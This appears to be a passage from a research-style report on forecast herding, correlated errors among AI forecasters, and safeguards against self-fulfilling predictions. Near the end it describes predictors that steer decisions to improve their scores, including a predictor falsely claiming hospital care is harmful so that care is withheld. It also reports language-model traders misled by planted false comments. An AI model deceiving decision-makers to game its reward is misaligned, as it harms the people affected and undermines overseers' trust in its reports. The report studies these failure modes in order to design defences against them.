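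Analysts' forecast revisions don't settle whether they herd either. *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's* notes that analysts tend to revise towards one another's forecasts, but may simply be responding to the same news at different times. If a company issues new guidance on Monday, an analyst who updates on Wednesday will seem to follow one who updated on Tuesday.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, avoid this problem with a test that compares forecasts with outcomes. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann, who later applied the test to forecasts of housing starts, explain that an honest forecaster should be too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever others forecast. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $2.00 a share, while one analyst's full information points to $2.10, with a standard deviation of 10 cents.

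| Published forecast | Behaviour | Chance that earnings fall below it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.05 | Herding | 31% |
| $2.10 | Honest | 50% |
| $2.15 | Anti-herding | 69% |

For forecasts below the consensus, the test counts how often earnings turn out higher than the forecast. It then averages the two results, which removes the effect of shocks that hit everyone. If an unexpected strike lowers earnings by 3 cents, honest forecasts will be too high 62% of the time when they are above the consensus and too low 38% of the time when they are below it, so the average is still 50%.

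This strength also limits what the test can show about self-confirming forecasts. The test measures how analysts use their information, so it can miss a mistake in that information. If all the analysts used the same AI system and it made every forecast 3 cents too high, the result would again be 50%. The test would also miss a forecast that had made itself true, because correct forecasts aren't systematically too high or too low.

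### Exaggeration in numerical forecasts

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that their earnings forecasts are too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information. *Do German security analysts herd?* applied the same test to German earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2005 and found that about 60% overshot actual earnings in the direction away from the consensus. If forecast errors are normally distributed, the typical forecast was about a quarter of a standard deviation too far from the consensus. With that bias, the analyst in the example would publish about $2.125 instead of $2.10.

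Forecasters of economic statistics often anti-herd too. Pierdzioch and colleagues found anti-herding in forecasts of housing starts, and Lobo found it in forecasts of a monthly index of American manufacturing. Lobo's explanation resembles the contest theory in that forecasters gain from being the best at a single point in time as well as from being accurate.

Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found anti-herding in most industrial economies but herding in a group of emerging markets. They linked the difference to the frequent crises in those emerging markets, and also found that forecasters herd when uncertainty is high.

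A more recent paper, *Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, challenges the results for earnings with a different method. It relies on a theory in which adding forecasters makes forecasts less dispersed if analysts gain by matching one another, and more dispersed if they gain by differing. The paper uses brokerage mergers as a natural experiment because they change the number of analysts who follow a company for reasons that have little to do with that company. It finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd, which conflicts with the contest theory's prediction of an incentive to differ. The finding conflicts less directly with the evidence of overshooting, because the merger test identifies how analysts respond to one another, while the earlier test measures how far their forecasts are from honest ones.

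The evidence about experience is just as mixed. Clement and Tse (2005) found that experienced analysts were more likely to make bold earnings forecasts, and that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, also found that forecasters became more radical as they grew older and more established, but their accuracy got worse. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, his data were *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, made by 118 economists and 15 econometric models. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the analysis with a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and contradicted Lamont's results. The Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made each forecast, which should weaken any concern for reputation,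 although the paper attributes the conflict more generally to a difference in survey method.

In *Herding among Investment Newsletters*, Graham (1999) found that newsletter writers were more likely to follow the recommendations of Value Line, a well-known investment adviser, if they had a high reputation to protect, if they had low ability, or if their private signals were correlated.

### Herding in recommendations

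Analysts also publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a share, and the evidence on these points more towards herding. Welch (2000), in *Herding among security analysts*, found that each recommendation influenced the next two analysts who revised theirs. Part of that influence came from fresh information in the latest revisions. But analysts followed the consensus just as strongly when it was wrong about later price movements as when it was right. If they had been following it because it contained good information, they should have followed it more strongly when it was right.

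Jegadeesh and Kim used share prices to separate imitation from shared information. They reasoned that if analysts are reluctant to depart from the consensus, one who does so must have stronger evidence, and the price should react more. They studied 49,255 recommendation revisions between 1993 and 2005, each a one-point move on a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy). They compared each new recommendation with the average of the other analysts' recommendations.

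The share's return that day was 0.75 percentage points higher for each additional point the new recommendation was above the consensus. For example, if an analyst upgrades a share from 3 to 4, the price should rise by about 1.1 percentage points more when the other analysts average 3 than when they average 4.5. The effect was stronger for downgrades, which suggests that analysts especially dislike being alone in giving bad news. Analysts at large brokerages herded more, while experience made no difference.

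If traders had been wrong to believe that analysts were herding, the extra price movement should have faded as they learned more. It was still 0.70 points after two months and 0.88 after six. The result also held when Jegadeesh and Kim left out revisions made within three days of an earnings announcement, or within five days of another analyst's revision. *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (Emory Business, 2011) reports on a later version of the study, which used more than two decades of share prices and recommendations and again found that the market allows for herding.

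Analysts may treat earnings forecasts and stock recommendations differently because of how people check them. A company soon announces its earnings, and anyone can then rank the forecasts by accuracy. A "buy" has no number and often no date, so it is harder to prove right and easier to defend if everyone else said the same. The herding that Rülke and colleagues found under high uncertainty fits this explanation, but the evidence from brokerage mergers doesn't.

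### How far analysts move prices

Herding can confirm itself only if forecasts affect what they predict. Jegadeesh and Kim found that shares fell an average of 3.14% relative to the market on the day an analyst downgraded them, and rose 2.03% on the day of an upgrade. Some of this movement may have come from news that prompted the revision. Six months later, the difference from the market had grown to −3.45% for downgrades and 4.85% for upgrades. These moves did not reverse, which suggests that analysts mostly brought real information to the market. If a price had fallen only because people believed the analyst, the fall should have at least partly reversed as the company's results came in.

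*Analyst Recommendations, Mutual Fund Herding, and Overreaction in Stock Prices* (2020) found such a reversal when large investors reacted together. Between 1994 and 2006, American mutual fund managers bought as a group after analysts' upgrades and, especially, sold as a group after downgrades. They herded more when analysts agreed more closely. Downgraded shares that funds sold heavily did worse than comparable shares at first but better later, so the pessimism had pushed prices too low. The downgrades were therefore self-confirming only for a time, whereas in a manipulative equilibrium prices would have stayed low.

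These studies don't test forecasts that can both influence an outcome and be scored exactly against it, such as forecasts of a share price. The evidence of exaggeration comes mainly from forecasts of company earnings and economic statistics, which analysts can hardly influence, while the evidence of influence comes from recommendations, which can't be scored like numerical forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse share price forecasts in theory.

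In their model, n analysts forecast a price that the market then sets rationally, using the analysts' forecasts and other public news. Let b be the weight the market gives to the analysts' average evidence and a the weight it gives to the other news. An honest analyst forecasting the price should give private evidence a weight of

(a + b) · τ/(τ + ν) + (b/n) · ν/(τ + ν).

The second term exists because the analyst's own forecast moves the price. Suppose private evidence is as precise as the common expectation, a is 0.3 and b is 0.5. With ten analysts, the weight is 0.425. If one analyst trained only on occasions when nobody saw their forecast, their weight would drop to about 0.4, because the other nine forecasts would still move the price. The same training would lower a lone analyst's weight from 0.65 to 0.3. Erasure therefore makes little difference in a large group of analysts, as in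 the company-profit example. The influence is harmless here because a rational market moves only as far as the evidence justifies.

### What trained predictors would share with analysts

Forecasters' worries about keeping their jobs don't apply to a predictor in training. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that honest forecasting is best if the evaluator commits in advance to judge forecasts only by the size of their errors, and a proper scoring rule is such a commitment. Erasure also removes the audience, because the predictor is scored on occasions when no reader saw its forecast. This kind of training therefore gives the predictor no reason to shade or exaggerate its forecasts.

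The owners of predictors can bring both incentives back. A firm that picks the top-ranked model in a public tournament will tend to favour models that exaggerate. A firm might also withdraw a model that fails conspicuously but keep one that makes the same mistakes as its rivals, much as brokerages treated the inexperienced analysts that Hong and colleagues studied. This would favour models that stay near the consensus.

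Exaggeration wouldn't prevent forecasts from confirming themselves, since the public may respond to their average. In the share example, suppose five firms publish 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The average is 0.60, and the share falls 60% of the time, just as it would if all five had published 0.60. The finding that analysts anti-herd is therefore little reassurance about AI forecasters.

Traders who learned to correct for herding among analysts may not be able to do the same for trained predictors either. They had years of recommendations to learn analysts' tendencies from, but a predictor's tendencies can change whenever a firm retrains it. Even traders who knew those tendencies perfectly couldn't correct for a mistake that all the predictors shared.

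The tendency to learn from other people's forecasts should carry over most directly to trained predictors, because it doesn't depend on careers. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment on company earnings forecasts that randomly varied what forecasters could see of one another's forecasts. Those who saw other forecasts gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate.

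Herding can make individual forecasts more accurate while making their average less accurate. Suppose ten forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of ten points. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Now suppose one publishes first and the other nine move halfway towards that forecast, which is the best way to combine two equally reliable estimates. The standard deviation of each follower's error falls to 7.1 points, but that of the average rises to 5.7, because every forecast now includes part or all of the first forecaster's error.

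The nine followers are not herding, because each moves only as far as the information justifies. A predictor trained to minimise its own error would learn to do the same if its inputs included rivals' forecasts. In the share example, suppose the first forecast is ten points too high and the followers' own evidence is correct. If the followers ignored the first forecast, the average would be one point too high, and the share's chance of falling would rise by half a point. If they moved halfway towards it, the average would be 5.5 points too high, and the chance would rise by 2.75 points. Most of that rise would still appear in the followers' erased records, because only one of the ten forecasts is missing on each of those days.

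## How alike independently trained AI forecasters are

In the last herding example, nine forecasters picked up part of the first one's mistake because they could read its forecast. Predictors with separate training runs and separate owners can also make the same mistake without reading one another's forecasts, if they learned from similar material in similar ways.

### Where shared mistakes come from

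Firms that forecast the same share's price train their predictors on much the same prices, company reports and news. If those data cover ten years in which no large bank failed, every predictor trained on them will probably underestimate the chance of a failure.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests that language models may also err alike because they have similar architectures and because developers fine-tune them on human ratings, which could give them similar habits of calibration. It also mentions overlapping training data, but doesn't separate the three effects. A more speculative idea is that models' internal representations of the world become more alike as the models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as a possible explanation, but notes that recent work has challenged it.

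Some forecasting firms build on the same base model. Spiro counts only about three to five major base models, so a hundred firms could all depend on those few.

Performative prediction is another source of shared error, because other predictors have already shaped the outcomes in the training data. The ten erasure-trained firms forecast a profit of 9.45 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6. They would share that error even if their algorithms had nothing in common.

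### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation c. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the error in the average forecast is

cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/n.

Adding forecasts shrinks the second term but not the first. If σ is ten percentage points and the errors are unrelated, the error of the average of a hundred forecasts has a standard deviation of one point. If c is 0.5, the standard deviation is 7.1 points. It is 7.4 points with only ten forecasts, so the other ninety reduce it by just 0.3 points.

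When the public responds to the average forecast, this remaining error changes the outcome. In the share example, where the outcome moves half as far as the forecast, the mistakes of a hundred unrelated forecasters would typically shift the chance of a fall by half a percentage point, and those of a hundred correlated forecasters by about three and a half. If nobody reacted to forecasts, the correlated forecasters would still be wrong together, but their errors wouldn't affect the share price.

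### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The answers became known between 2019 and 2025. Spiro gave each model the question and its background, asked for a single probability, and subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) to get the error. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77.

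The models were newer than many of the events, so they may have known some of the answers. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were correct and extremely confident. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The variance formula gives about 1.2 for three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77, and at most 1.3 for any number of forecasters with that correlation.

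This way of measuring errors exaggerates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose every question is a coin toss, and two forecasters' answers scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both forecasts are usually too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no, so their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in crowds, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar yes-or-no questions.

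Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels out the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. We can calculate the typical size of that difference (its root mean square) from Spiro's published scores, biases and correlations.

| Models | Correlation of errors | Typical difference between forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 25 points |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 29 points |
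| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 29 points |

These models were therefore far from copies of one another. If one had said 40%, another could easily have said 65%.

The models' average errors, which the correlations leave out, are better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", GPT-4o by 12 points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. The average overestimate across models was highest for technology questions, at 25 points, and lowest for geopolitics, at 7. Consulting all three wouldn't remove such a bias. If they overestimated the chance of the share's fall by 11 points on average, publishing their forecasts would add 5.5 points to the real chance.

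The results may not apply to today's forecasters. The models worked only from the text of the question, and their average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, about twice the Metaculus crowd's 0.084. The AI forecasters that matched superforecasters in 2026 are much more accurate, and systems like those of the prediction-market start-ups do extensive research before forecasting. Better research should remove some shared mistakes, but it could add new ones if the systems all find the same misleading article.

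### Whether people pick up the models' errors

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. Metaculus users forecast 179 of the questions both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For these questions, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after January 2023 to see whether it had moved towards the language models' forecasts.

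The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the crowd's and the models' forecasts were also moving towards the truth as news arrived. After Spiro adjusted for this, a model forecast ten points above the crowd's was associated with only 0.23 points of extra movement, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. If the true effect had been that size, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The data are compatible with anything from a small movement away from the models to an extra 0.7 points towards them. The test also used models that people couldn't have consulted in early 2023. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, so they have less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot.

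In a third test, Spiro compared the models' average bias on each of five topics with the crowd's. The correlation was 0.87 on questions that ended before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 on later ones. Spiro infers that the models learned biases people already had. That is plausible, but five topics are too few to establish it, and a random reshuffling test found no significant change between the periods. Shared outcomes could inflate the correlation here too. If unusually few of the predicted technologies arrived, both people and models would look too optimistic about technology.

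A forecast can affect the outcome only if it influences its audience. In a market, that audience is the traders who use the models, including automated traders, and Spiro's test doesn't cover them.

### Why better traders can make a riskier market

Ross and colleagues study language models that trade, and split each trader's order into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and moves the price towards that value. The other part might come from a recent trend, a limit on cash or a piece of commentary. The variance formula applies to this second part, and they use "risk floor" to mean the term that doesn't shrink.

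The floor, cσ², depends on how large each trader's non-corrective orders are and how similar they are across traders. A better model may trade more accurately, which reduces σ, but it may also respond more like other good models, which raises c. If σ falls from 10 to 8 while c rises from 0.2 to 0.6, every trader has improved, but the floor rises from 20 to 38.4, and the standard deviation of the group's combined error grows from 4.5 to 6.2.

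Ross and colleagues tested whether better models are more alike by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in price gap, trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders that the price gap explained, then correlated the remainders between models. Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests had more similar remainders. Depending on the test, ability and a shared developer together explained 47% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs. A shared developer made no significant difference, so buying models from several companies may not add much diversity.

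The leftover part of a single model's orders had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5. The link with ability is less certain than its p-value of about 0.001 implies, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so aren't independent. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a shared leftover isn't necessarily a mistake. Two models that both trade less when prices are volatile may both be right. The experiment links ability to similarity but doesn't show that the floor rises with ability.

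Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the others placed random orders. Replacing random traders with language models always brought the price closer to the true value. With only language models trading, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable on general tests, but it left the largest gap because it traded the most cautiously and so corrected the price more slowly, not because of correlated errors.

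The results reversed when every trader read the same eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. As language models replaced random traders, the price moved further from the true value. With only language models trading, the gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when the comments were false.

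This shows how much damage shared false information can do, but it isn't a clean test of the risk floor. The comments told the models to trade on the lower value, so even models with very different habits could have failed together. Each market also contained copies of one model, unlike the laboratory market of six different models. Ross and colleagues give a convincing theoretical explanation of "why better models can create riskier systems", but they haven't shown that improving the models in a mixed market makes it riskier.

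### When similar traders change the value itself

In Ross and colleagues' simulation, trading moves an asset's price but never its true value. In Meng and Chen's *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), the true value moves toward the price by a fraction β of the gap between them. This could happen because a company with a falling share price has to pay more to borrow. With β at 0.28, a price ten points below the true value reduces that value by 2.8 points.

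A share φ of investors use AI, and their estimates contain a common error whose strength is ρ. Meng and Chen call the result algorithmic herding, although these investors don't copy one another. They trade alike because their models make the same mistake. The strength of the feedback is

r = φρβ/λ′,

where λ′ measures how far trading moves the price. Large losses are then multiplied by 1/(1 − r).

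The share example has a similar multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, because its feedback slope is 0.5. Suppose all the firms retrain without erasure, and a flaw in their shared method adds five points to every estimate they make from their records. Their forecasts settle at 70% instead of 60%, so the five-point error doubles to ten.

Some of Meng and Chen's conclusions follow mathematically from their model. The price fluctuations caused by the common error don't vanish however many investors there are. If β is zero, these fluctuations remain, but r is also zero, so nothing multiplies large losses. Meng and Chen also claim that r rises faster than the share of investors using AI, because λ′ falls as that share grows. This step is hard to interpret because a lower λ′ should mean that the market absorbs trades more easily, but they describe it as a loss of market depth.

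Meng and Chen estimated the size of the effect by calibration, choosing their model's inputs to fit observed data. They set φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at about 0.28, and concluded that large losses would be 18% to 54% bigger. They inferred β, which they call their least directly identified input, from how long gaps between prices and estimated values last. But such gaps also last when investors are slow to learn. Their simulation of 500 investors has the same limitation. In it, the largest fall in price grew from 13.8% to 39.8% when the share of investors using AI rose from 10% to 90% and ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

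Meng and Chen's evidence from real portfolios is only suggestive. American investment managers have to report their shareholdings every quarter, and Meng and Chen analysed 99.5 million reported positions from 2013 to 2024. The average similarity between large managers' portfolios, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 from then up to 2022. The overlap between their ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. AI could have caused these increases, but so could the growth of index funds or of a few giant technology companies. Meng and Chen try to exclude such explanations with statistical controls and placebo tests, but say they can't rule them all out.

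Quarterly holdings data also can't show whether AI traders react alike within minutes. Meng and Chen's figures for intraday price moves during past crashes come from their model, not from trading records.

### What regulators have observed

Regulators have seen AI use spread, but their warnings about similar models are mostly about future risks. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that future AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis. A year later, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. Breeden expected the risk to increase, "potentially rapidly".

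The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

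*Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank's deputy governor (Breeden, 2026), discusses how AI agents are changing markets and payments. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes Breeden as saying that the Bank is experimenting with simulations to learn which features of agents could cause herding. Business Quarter describes one such project, in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. It also reports the Bank's warning that agents could amplify market stress even if each one works as intended.

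Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, also warned in November about traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). That month, the European Central Bank published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). It found that using the same technology could expose firms to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

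The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, recently produced 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including testing and management oversight, according to Business Quarter. Meng and Chen say that the Board and the International Monetary Fund identified AI-driven convergence as an emerging concern in 2024 reports.

### Near copies on an erased day

Erasure is less effective when firms make similar errors, because the forecasts still in circulation resemble the one a firm has withheld. Suppose ten firms with equal influence forecast the share, and one misreads some news and forecasts ten points too high. If the firms' errors are unrelated, the other forecasts are right on average, and withholding the mistaken one removes its whole effect on the share.

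If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, then when one firm is ten points too high, the other nine are on average five points too high, even though none of them has seen its forecast. Withholding the first firm's forecast then reduces the effect on the chance of a fall only from 2.75 points to 2.25. The outcome therefore still partly confirms the firm's mistake on a day when its forecast is erased.

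In general, if a silent firm's influence disappears for the day, the fraction of this effect that survives the firm's erasure is

(n − 1)c / (1 + (n − 1)c).

With a correlation c of 0.5, a third of the effect remains with two firms, 82% with ten and 98% with a hundred. If the forecasts are exact copies, c is 1 and the formula gives (n − 1)/n, which is the influence that remains when erasures are rare.

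A lasting bias is worse than a one-day mistake because each retraining builds on it. Suppose a flaw adds five points to what a predictor learns from its erased records. A lone firm with the flaw will have a forecast five points higher. If only one of ten firms has the flaw, its forecast will be about 5.2 points higher and the others' about 0.4 points higher. If all ten have it, every forecast will be nine points higher, almost as much as the ten points they would gain without erasure.

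Shared mistakes can also push firms from one equilibrium to another. In the bank example, a false report that led all thirty-one firms to forecast 80% would have the same lasting effect as the fraud scare. If it led only fifteen to do so and the rest kept forecasting 10%, the average would be about 44%, and retraining would return all the forecasts to 10%.

More varied models would make such accidents less likely, but they wouldn't restore the protection that erasure gives a lone firm. Even firms with unrelated errors would learn from days when their rivals had published.

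## Safeguards that cover several predictors at once

A firm's erased days show what happens when only that firm withholds its forecast. To learn what happens when nobody publishes, all the firms need to withhold their forecasts on the same day, which almost never happens if each firm draws its erased days separately.

### One draw for all firms

Under shared erasure, a single random draw determines whether all firms publish or withhold that day's forecasts, and the firms train only on the days when they withheld them. This closes the gap that Armstrong and O'Rourke pointed out between what one of two oracles learns, 𝔼(F | E₁), and what its users want to know, 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂). The shared draw makes the erasure events E₁ and E₂ the same, so the two quantities are equal.

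Suppose three firms each withhold 1% of their daily forecasts, choosing the days at random. If each firm makes its own draw, all three are silent on the same day once in a million trading days, or about once in 4,000 years. If they share one draw, this happens once in a hundred trading days, or two or three times a year. To get that many silent days from separate draws, each of the three firms would have to withhold 22% of its forecasts. With ten firms, each would have to withhold 63%.

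The remaining influence is then zero, however many firms there are. A hundred firms forecasting the company's profit would learn to predict 6 instead of 10.28, and the company would earn 7.8 when they all published their forecasts, the same as with a single oracle.

The drawback is that no firm issues forecasts on those days, so customers can't turn to a competitor. The firms also have little data to learn from. After fifty silent days, an estimate of a 30% chance has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and averaging the firms' forecasts doesn't reduce this error because they have all seen the same fifty outcomes.

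Firms could take turns instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest something similar for "low-bandwidth" oracles, which can only choose from a short list of answers believed to be safe. Because two such answers could be dangerous in combination, they propose settling the first oracle's reward before running the second. If ten firms took turns to forecast the share, each would be the only forecaster on its day, so erasing its forecast would leave the market with none. But each firm could publish only one day in ten, or once every two and a half years if the firms were forecasting a quarterly profit.

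### Joining and checking

A firm has good commercial reasons to stay out of a shared scheme. In the share example, members publish 0.3 and the share then falls 45% of the time. A small outsider that trains on ordinary days can correctly publish 0.45, which gives it an expected score of about −0.25, compared with the members' −0.27. It also has about a hundred times as much training data, and on silent days its forecast is the only one in the market.

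Some of the rules would be easy to check. Each morning, firms could give sealed forecasts to a third party before a public lottery number determined whether they would be released. Anyone could then see whether a member had published on a silent day, but it would be harder to tell whether the member had sent its forecast privately to clients. A fund that trades on its own forecasts would also have to stop trading on silent days, because its orders move the price much as a published forecast does.

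Auditors could check the training rule from the forecasts. If the share falls on 30% of silent days and 45% of ordinary ones, a member that keeps publishing forecasts near 45% is probably training on the wrong days. Auditors would need enough silent days to tell the two percentages apart, which would take decades if only 1% of days were silent.

### When only some firms join

In the bank example, the scheme can work with a minority of firms. Let w be the members' combined share of influence. The members train on jointly silent days, and depositors count each missing forecast as 0.1. Everyone else trains on ordinary days. If members publish a and outsiders publish b, an equilibrium requires

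a = f(0.1w + (1 − w)b)

b = f(wa + (1 − w)b).

The first equation describes the silent days, when only the outsiders publish, and the second describes the ordinary days, when everyone does. The table shows where the forecasts settle if they all start at 0.9.

| Members' share of influence | Members' forecast | Outsiders' forecast (also the chance of a run) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
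| 15% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 18% | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 19% or more | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The high equilibrium disappears when the members' share passes about 18.9%. Just below that point, a run still follows about 79% of the time. With thirty-one equal firms, eliminating the high equilibrium takes at least six members. The members' lower forecasts make ordinary days a little calmer, so the outsiders learn to forecast lower numbers, which makes the silent days calmer too. With a 25% share, the outsiders' forecasts drop below 0.5 after eighteen rounds of retraining, but with 19% it takes well over a hundred.

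This result depends on depositors treating silence as a sign of calm. If they instead average whatever forecasts they can find, then on silent days they respond to the outsiders' forecast of 0.9, and a run follows 90% of the time. The members then learn to forecast 0.9 as well, so the high equilibrium survives until every firm has joined.

The company's profit falls without any such threshold, from 10.5 with no members to 10.3 when members have 19% of the influence, 9.4 when they have half and 7.8 when everyone joins. A regulator recruiting members would therefore see little benefit from the first few.

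### Asking about a world without rivals

A firm could ask its predictor to assume silence instead of arranging it. The predictor would estimate how likely the share is to fall if traders ignored every forecast, including those of rivals. This needs no agreement between firms, but the training data contains no such day, so the predictor has to rely on its model of how people respond. The oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, whose erasures happen only inside its planning model, has the same weakness.

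Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately letting a predictor's forecasts affect outcomes on a small scale, then adding the results to the training data so that the predictor learns what effects its forecasts have. They also require that the mechanisms producing future outcomes already operated in the past. That condition is reasonable for a familiar response, such as traders selling after a gloomy forecast, but nobody has observed how traders respond when every forecaster stops issuing forecasts.

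Extrapolation can still work. When the thirty-one firms publish 0.79 for the bank and erase independently, a run follows on 78.9% of days when exactly one firm is silent and 76.6% of days when exactly two are. A predictor that extrapolated linearly to all thirty-one being silent would estimate 11%, close to the true 10%.

That accuracy is partly luck, because f happens to be nearly straight over this range. Any error in the slope is also multiplied by thirty. With a 1% erasure rate, the firm would need roughly 60,000 erased occasions to bring the standard error of its estimate down to nine points. If depositors were alarmed when every forecast was missing, but not when only one or two were, the firm could not learn this from any amount of such data.

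### Paying forecasters to beat one another

Hudson proposes a fix for predictors that steer the outcomes they forecast. Two or more predictors forecast the same thing, and each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. If one predictor makes the outcome easier to forecast, all the scores rise equally and no predictor's reward increases.

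With the quadratic score, the part that depends on how unpredictable the outcome is cancels. If two firms publish p₁ and p₂ and the real probability is q, the first firm's expected reward is

(q − p₂)² − (q − p₁)².

Joint scoring rewards a firm for being closer to the real probability than its rival. Two equal firms that forecast the share and maximise their own scores publish 0.70. Under the joint rule, they publish 0.60, the fixed point. This removes the reward for steering, but the share still falls twice as often as it would have without forecasts, so joint scoring solves a different problem from shared erasure.

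The joint rule can also create a new incentive to make a rival wrong when it is applied directly to public forecasts. Suppose two equal firms both publish a 0.9 chance of a run on the bank. If one switches to 0, the average drops to 0.45 and the chance of a run to 41%. That is 41 points from the switcher's forecast but 49 from its rival's, so the switcher wins. The tactic ends a panic in this example, but it could start one if the tipping point were 0.4 instead of 0.6.

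Hudson avoids this problem by having the predictors give a single decision-maker conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what would follow from each action the decision-maker might take. A forecast can then influence the outcome only by influencing the choice of action.

A lone predictor can exploit that influence. In Hudson's hospital example, where extra care cuts the death rate from 90% to 20%, an honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of −0.09 if patients get no care and −0.16 if they do. The predictor therefore gets its best score by claiming that care would raise the death rate above 90%. The hospital then withholds care, so nobody discovers that the claim was false. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

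The lie fails when there is a second predictor. Suppose the first predictor forecasts that 95% of patients will die even with care, and the second forecasts the true rate of 20%. The hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each action, so it gives the care, and most patients live. The second predictor earns 0.56 and the first loses 0.56.

Hudson proves that this works in general under these conditions:

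- There are at least two predictors, and they all know the true probabilities.
- Each predictor's reward is its own proper score minus the others' average.
- The decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the best one.

In every equilibrium, the decision-maker then takes the action it would have chosen with full knowledge, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Predictors have no reason to lie about the other actions, though they may still be wrong about them. The decision-maker can usually average the forecasts instead if there are exactly two predictors, but averaging can fail with three or more because one honest predictor may not outweigh several that understate the value of the best action. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule gives this guarantee, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

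### What Hudson's experiment tested

Hudson tested the rule in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the action that looked best. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering by making the training account for how each forecast changed the decision.

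Without the joint rule, the model became very accurate about whichever action was chosen, because it pushed the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Its average accuracy across the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the joint rule, accuracy and results both kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer decisions. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model removed this behavior faster and more fully than training that stopped rewarding it.

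The competitors in these experiments were copies or variants of one model, so they shared nearly all their information, but predictors with separate owners may share less. If one rival has no information and always forecasts 50%, its quadratic score is −0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the other predictor's score doesn't change the other predictor's incentive to steer the outcome. Hudson lists relaxing the assumption of shared information as future work.

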